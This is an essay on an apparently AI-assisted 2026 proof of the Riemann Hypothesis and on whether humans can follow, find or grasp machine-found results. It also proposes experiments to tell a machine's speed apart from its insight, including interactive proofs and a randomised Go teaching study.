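On 2 December, Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). It shows that it is enough to look at the prime sums at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. MeteoWeb explains that the value at *j*⁴ gets a weight of 4*j*³. This is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so each value stands in for the gap after it. For example, the gap between 100⁴ and 101⁴ is 4,060,401, and the weight at 100⁴ is 4,000,000. If the weighted average of these values stays below a certain limit, no zeros lie off the line.

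People can read Holtz's argument in an afternoon, but it covers the part that was already easier to understand. She acknowledges that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs, so the title of the note slightly overstates what she shows.

Others tried to write out the whole argument, as the table shows.

| Version | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code | 17.4 million lines | Nothing |
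| Rubinstein's second draft | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses without proof |
| Compact Lean code | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | No complete human review |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's version | 1,155 pages | No complete human review |
| Holtz's note | 6 pages | The main arithmetic bound |

A group at the University of Zagreb, led by Siniša Slijepčević, also produced an account of the whole proof. He says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten other summaries appeared within a day of the announcement, but covered only the top 15 to 20% of the argument. The rest was mostly the construction of the chain of theta lifts, which he calls the theta tower. He compares it to a very deep hole that his team had to dig layer by layer. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, and mathematicians sent them hundreds of instructions to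 keep them from getting lost.

The Zagreb group noticed that some key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whom the code doesn't mention. A reader who knows their work can connect these steps to something familiar, though this doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

### People who read with machines

AI helped with nearly all of these explanations. Rubinstein wrote his drafts with Claude and two other AI systems. Claude wrote the code and the explanations in Sernau's version. AI also did much of the work on the two longest written accounts. Holtz had help from ChatGPT.

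A mathematician who comes to understand a proof through a machine's explanation still understands it. But the kernels checked only the Lean code. A thousand pages of fluent prose could misdescribe a correct proof, and readers might believe they understood the proof when they had followed a different argument. Somebody has to compare the prose with the code, and by early December nobody had independently reviewed a complete written version.

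Two weeks after the announcement, there was no simple answer to whether people understood the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, pointed out that no human yet fully understood it. Slijepčević was more optimistic, saying that mathematicians already understood the main elements well and that a professional could now read and check the whole proof, though this would probably take several years.

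The Clay Institute's rules also require more than a computer check. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said its rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that it had not decided what to do about the prize.

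### How much of the difficulty was length?

The original code was clearly something people *cannot follow*. Reading it at one line a second without sleep would take 201 days, and nobody could keep track of how the lines fitted together. But more than 99% of its length was unnecessary. The compact version uses the same three axioms as the original, so it did not become shorter by assuming more, as proofs do in Gödel's speed-up theorem.

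Counting lines is a poor way to measure how much mathematics a proof contains. Axiom's agents also translated the Stacks Project, a reference work by human mathematicians, into Lean. Its 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or about 2,100 lines per page. At that rate, Alpöge's code would correspond to about 8,300 pages and the compact version to 36. Since the full written accounts have more than a thousand pages, each line of the compact code must contain far more mathematics.

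A proof of a thousand pages or more is very long, but people have written longer ones. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than ten thousand journal pages. About a hundred mathematicians contributed, and perhaps nobody has read all of it, but mathematicians understand it collectively because each part has people who know it well.

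The new proof is also hard to understand because it draws on so many subjects. It combines classical work on primes with elliptic curves, theta lifts and several branches of modern algebra, including Galois representations and Iwasawa theory. Few mathematicians know all these subjects, and Alpöge lacked knowledge of at least one. A model that has read the literature in every field has an advantage in finding such a combination. But each of these fields has human experts, who could divide the proof among themselves.

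The proof would be beyond human understanding only if it contained a step that experts still couldn't make sense of after learning the background and seeing it well explained. Length and breadth alone wouldn't be enough. The theta tower is the most likely place for such a step, because it is deep in the argument and the early summaries didn't reach it. However, nobody who has worked on it has reported one. Slijepčević described a messy structure that took a lot of digging, and he thinks it contains the most valuable ideas.

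Two weeks is too short to be sure, and the people who report progress have relied heavily on AI. They may later find that they can repeat the steps of the tower but can't do anything new with it. So far, though, the proof looks like hard mathematics in a poor early write-up.

### Could people have found it?

The idea that people *could not find* the proof is harder to dismiss. Many of the best mathematicians had thought about the problem over 167 years. Shortly before the announcement, Terence Tao, another winner of the Fields Medal, said that it needed something beyond current AI and suggested that a proof might come in 2050, according to the newsletter thezvi. In March, he had said that mathematicians prize the problem because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before.

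So far the proof looks like a new connection between ideas that people had already developed in existing fields. This suggests that people failed to find it more because it is hard to search through an enormous number of possible combinations than because of a limit of the human mind.

An earlier result by Alpöge supports this reading. In August, he and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that slightly more than two-thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of slightly more than 5/12. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, has since obtained essentially the same fraction by combining two older papers, one by Enrico Bombieri and the other by M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have done this 26 years before Claude. Knowing that the result is true makes it much easier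 to see which two papers to combine, but nothing in either paper was beyond human reach.

People also still help find proofs. OpenAI's October release included proofs of a weaker statement called the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis, which says that no zeros lie in a region further to the right of the line. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gives a new proof. Its author had the idea, the model GPT-6.1 Sol produced the first version, and the author improved it.

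There may even be a proof made without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo worked on the problem for twelve years and had shown his manuscript to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. It is 940 pages long, and Masullo says it is far from ready. *Riemannova hypotéza padla*, a blog post, says the manuscript would give a slightly stronger result if correct, but may contain gaps. Many earlier attempts have failed, but if other mathematicians can complete this one, then one person came close to a proof at about the same time as Alpöge and Claude.

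Slijepčević believes there is a shorter, more elegant proof that a mathematician could understand intuitively. Several elegant attempts by people are missing only one or two pieces. His group is now looking in the theta tower for an idea that would fill one of these gaps.

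## How could the claim be tested?

We can't tell exactly why people found the Riemann proof hard, because it was not an experiment. Researchers could learn more from tests that measure speed separately from quality, and finding an idea separately from following or grasping it.

| Test | Sense of "cannot" | Evidence for a limit | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people more time, teams and tools | Find | They still miss what the machine found | They catch up |
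| Run different algorithms on equal hardware | None by itself, but it isolates quality | One algorithm does far better | They do about equally well |
| Give people and machines tasks with more and more variables or dimensions | Follow | People drop to chance where machines don't | Both fail at about the same level |
| Shorten and restate a machine's result | Follow | Part of it stays too long to take in | A readable version appears |
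| Teach the idea to experts | Grasp | They do no better than a control group | They use it on new problems |

### Taking speed out of the comparison

One test is to give a team of people much longer on a problem than the machine needed, with any tools except the machine. If the machine needs an hour and the team gets a year, the team has nearly 9,000 times as long. If the team still fails, the machine's lead probably isn't just speed. But people get bored, and team members have to explain things to each other, which a single fast mind would not. Nobody can rule out that the team would have succeeded in a second year, either.

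Most published comparisons give people far less time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. We can't tell from those figures whether the researcher would make it 52 times faster in a month or never.

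Two programs are easier to compare, because they can run on the same computer. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared SAT solvers, the kind of program that settled Keller's conjecture in dimension 7, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the best score in each case.

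| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Best solver from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

Each column compares algorithms on the same computer, and the newer ones solved more problems in both. The best new solver on the old computer even solved more than the best old solver on the new one. The oldest solver solved only three more problems on a computer twenty years newer.

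The new solvers may lead partly because developers had often used these problems to tune their programs. With neural networks, researchers would also have to decide whether to count the computation used in training. People wrote all six solvers, so the result shows that better algorithms matter but not that any are beyond us.

### Speed and taste in AI research

AI researchers make a similar distinction. They use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing promising experiments and learning from the results. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, treats taste separately from coding. Automated coding lets a project run experiments faster until it runs short of computing power, while better taste makes each experiment more useful.

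The forecasters assume that the best researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. They also estimated whether better research taste could make progress accelerate without faster coding or more computing power. In the median case it could not, because each doubling of the rate of progress took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of their simulations, the doublings got faster. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces the forecast, says that some of its numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. A rival forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), doesn't separate taste from engineering.

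Attempts to measure quality directly have all had problems. A survey by METR (2026) distinguishes the value of people's work from its speed. Someone might, for example, use AI to quickly build a data dashboard that hardly matters to the project. Respondents' median estimate was that AI had changed the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but these self-reported estimates may be wrong.

Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement.

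In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing. The estimate for human experts was 77%. More thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but didn't consistently improve any other model's score, so extra time doesn't seem to make up for poor judgement here.

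This test can't detect taste better than ours, because its right answers are human preferences. A model with superhuman taste would lose marks whenever it disagreed with the researchers. A fairer test would run the proposed experiments and see which ones produced useful results. The AI Futures Project has since reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, whose tasks have checkable answers. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on those tasks, although it was close to chance on TASTE.

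### More variables, more dimensions

Halford's volunteers did no better than chance when five variables interacted. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) used his way of grading tasks to test Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. In one set of puzzles, the models saw a grid of numbers with one missing and chose from eight answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. The rules differed in how many other numbers the missing one depended on.

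| The missing number is | Numbers involved | Accuracy, smaller to larger grids |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the others, or a fixed amount more than the last | 1 or 2 | Almost perfect |
| The sum of four earlier numbers | 4 | 56–64% to 77–87% |
| The sum of five earlier numbers | 5 | 41–50% to 53–64% |
| The sum of its neighbours, minus as many sevens as possible | 6 | About 12% |

Larger grids give more examples of the rule, which helped with four or five numbers but not with six. In tests on some of the puzzles, letting the models write up to four times as much before answering added only two or three percentage points.

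These models may have had more trouble discovering the rule than holding six things together. Someone who knows the rule can add six numbers one at a time and remember only the running total, but the interactions in Halford's puzzles can't be worked out that way. The results therefore don't establish that the models have a limit much like ours. The study also compared the models only with each other, and all three date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

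*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tested both people and language models. Five models answered questions about personal relations, and their average accuracy fell from 93.0% at complexity 3 to 82.4% at complexity 6. People took only the complexity 3 version, so we don't know whose accuracy would fall faster as complexity increases.

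The number puzzles could also test higher dimensions, but the published tests stop at three. A number can have up to 8 neighbours in a flat grid, 26 in a three-dimensional one and 80 in a four-dimensional one. *MazeEval* (2025) and *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tested language models on mazes, and in *MazeEval* scores fell substantially as the mazes grew. No recent model seems to have a published score on a four-dimensional maze like Aflalo and Graziano's.

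A good score on such a maze would need careful interpretation. Suppose a model goes 5 units forward, 3 left, 4 up and 2 towards hot. It can find the way back by writing down these numbers and reversing the signs, and so can a person with a pencil. In a fair test, either both or neither could take notes.

### Shortening what machines find

The Riemann code became 229 times shorter within a week. Researchers could shorten other results more systematically by having several teams work on each part and recording which parts stop getting shorter. They would also need to test readers' understanding, because the shortest code is often the hardest to read. They could do this by planting errors in the explanation and seeing whether readers notice.

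If an editor fails to shorten part of a proof, a cleverer editor may still succeed. A computer could in principle check every shorter string of symbols to see whether it is a proof, but this is hopeless in practice because fifty symbols can form about 10^170 strings of a hundred characters.

The part may also be a mass of separate cases with no idea connecting them. To test this, we could give the machine similar problems and see whether it can predict the answers without going through all the cases again. If it can, it has a shortcut that we lack.

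### Teaching with a control group

The grandmaster study had no control group, and everyone in the retinal study had the same lesson. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 1,155 people, though on a much simpler idea. Players made ten moves through a network of points and won or lost points on each link. The best strategy goes against most people's instincts, because it meant accepting early losses to reach links worth 400 points each.

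The researchers divided the players into thirty populations, each with five generations of eight. Players in later generations could watch someone from the previous generation. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines.

In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In the populations with machines, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of the fifteen somebody was still using it in the last generation. About 30% to 50% of people in each later generation of these populations could also describe the strategy in words, compared with almost nobody in the all-human populations.

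This is good evidence that people can learn and pass on an idea they rarely find. But they may rarely find it because they work more slowly than machines. In the same five minutes of practice, people got through six networks and machines got through 1,000. With 1,000 networks each, many more people might have found the strategy.

A study of experts could use the same design. One group would study examples of the machine's idea, and a control group would study other examples for the same time and with the same feedback. If the first group did better on new problems, that would show that humans can grasp the idea.

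If it did no better, that would not prove closure. The teacher might have misunderstood the idea, the lesson might have been too short, or the notation might have been wrong. Someone who tried to teach long division in Roman numerals would fail with most pupils and might wrongly conclude that they could not learn division. Repeated failures with different teachers and notations would make closure more likely, but an untried notation might still work.

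### Ideas that never reach the classroom

Successfully teaching people an idea from a machine shows only that they can learn that idea. The ideas researchers manage to teach are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone first has to extract them from the machine in a form people can study.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 ideas, of which humans cannot grasp 300. It can express 600 of its ideas in a usable form, including only five that humans cannot grasp. If researchers pick twenty of the 600 at random and try to teach them to people, there is an 84% chance that they pick none of those five. All twenty lessons could then succeed, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that humans can grasp every idea the machine has.

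Brinkmann and colleagues sort discoveries by how hard they are to make and how hard they are to pass on. They expect machines to change human culture most through ideas that are hard to find but not too hard to teach. They place AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outside this category; it has not yet given scientists new intuitions. A study that tries to teach people what machines have learned would never include AlphaFold's method, because nobody knows what to teach.

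To avoid this bias, researchers could choose at random from the problems that the machine solves and people don't, before anyone has tried to explain the solutions. They would then count the solutions that nobody managed to explain.

### Checking an answer without understanding it

Researchers would then need some way to know that the machine's unexplained answers are right. They can sometimes do this without understanding them.

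A colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her. A friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Her friend then says whether she swapped them, and they repeat this twenty times. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If he is right all twenty times, she can be almost certain that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know what the difference looks like.

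Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such proofs can go remarkably far. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, concerns a checker with modest computing power who can toss coins and question an immensely powerful machine that she doesn't trust. She can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

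The proof relies on a trick for checking enormous sums. Suppose the machine claims that 2*xy* + *x* + 3*y* adds up to 10 over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. We can confirm this directly, since 0 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, but with a hundred variables there would be 2^100 terms. The checker instead deals with one variable at a time:

1. She asks for the total over both values of *y*, with *x* left open. The machine answers 4*x* + 3. She tries 0 and 1 for *x* and gets 3 + 7 = 10, as claimed.
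2. She picks a random value for *x*, say 5, which makes 4*x* + 3 equal to 23. She asks for the original formula with *x* = 5 and *y* left open. The machine answers 13*y* + 5. She tries 0 and 1 for *y* and gets 5 + 18 = 23.
3. She picks a random value for *y*, say 8, which makes 13*y* + 5 equal to 109. She then works out the original formula for *x* = 5 and *y* = 8, and also gets 80 + 5 + 24 = 109.

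If the claimed total were false, the machine could pass step 1 only by giving a wrong formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most one value of *x*, so unless the checker picked that value, the machine would have to give another wrong formula in step 2. Her own calculation in step 3 would almost certainly show that this second formula was wrong. With a hundred variables, she would need a hundred rounds of this instead of 2^100 additions.

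The check shows that the total is right but not why. So researchers can include results that nobody understands, but they have to test understanding separately, for example by asking people to use the idea on a new problem. The method also works only for claims in exact mathematical form, so it couldn't check whether a government policy is wise.

### A study that someone could run

Go would suit a study that combines several of these tests, because it has superhuman programs and thousands of strong amateurs. It could work like this:

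1. **Choose positions.** Take a million random positions from a program's games against itself, and let the program choose a move in each without looking ahead. Keep the positions where a long search confirms that its move is much better than the one a strong amateur would probably play.
2. **Group them.** Put positions with similar activation vectors together and pick twelve groups at random. Nobody may drop a group because it looks hard to explain.
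3. **Remove speed.** Give teams of three professionals up to a day for each of five positions per group, with boards and paper but no computer.
4. **Write lessons.** Prepare three two-hour lessons for each group, one by professionals, one by a language model that can consult the program, and one that consists only of examples with feedback.
5. **Teach.** Recruit 240 strong amateurs and give each of them lessons on six groups chosen at random. For the other six, they spend the same time on unrelated positions. Each group then has 120 taught players, 40 for each kind of lesson, and 120 controls.
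6. **Test.** Give everyone eight new positions from every group, straight after the lessons, and eight more a month later.
7. **Train a machine student.** Train an older, weaker version of the program on other positions from each group, and test it on the same new positions.

If untaught players find the program's move 30% of the time, a lesson that raises this to 40% should be easy to detect. With 40 players and eight positions each, chance would typically shift the difference by about three points, or somewhat more if players vary a lot in skill.

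If the professionals find the move within a day, the program's advantage is mostly speed. If they miss it but the amateurs learn it, people can grasp the idea but may be unable to find it themselves. If the machine student improves but no lesson helps people, the group of positions may contain an idea that humans cannot understand. If the machine student doesn't improve either, the positions may have no single idea in common.

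The researchers would then give the unlearned groups to new teachers with new notations and more time, and count how many remained unlearned. If the number fell to zero, none of the sampled ideas would be closed to us. If it stopped falling after years of serious effort, closure would start to look like the best explanation for at least some ideas about Go.
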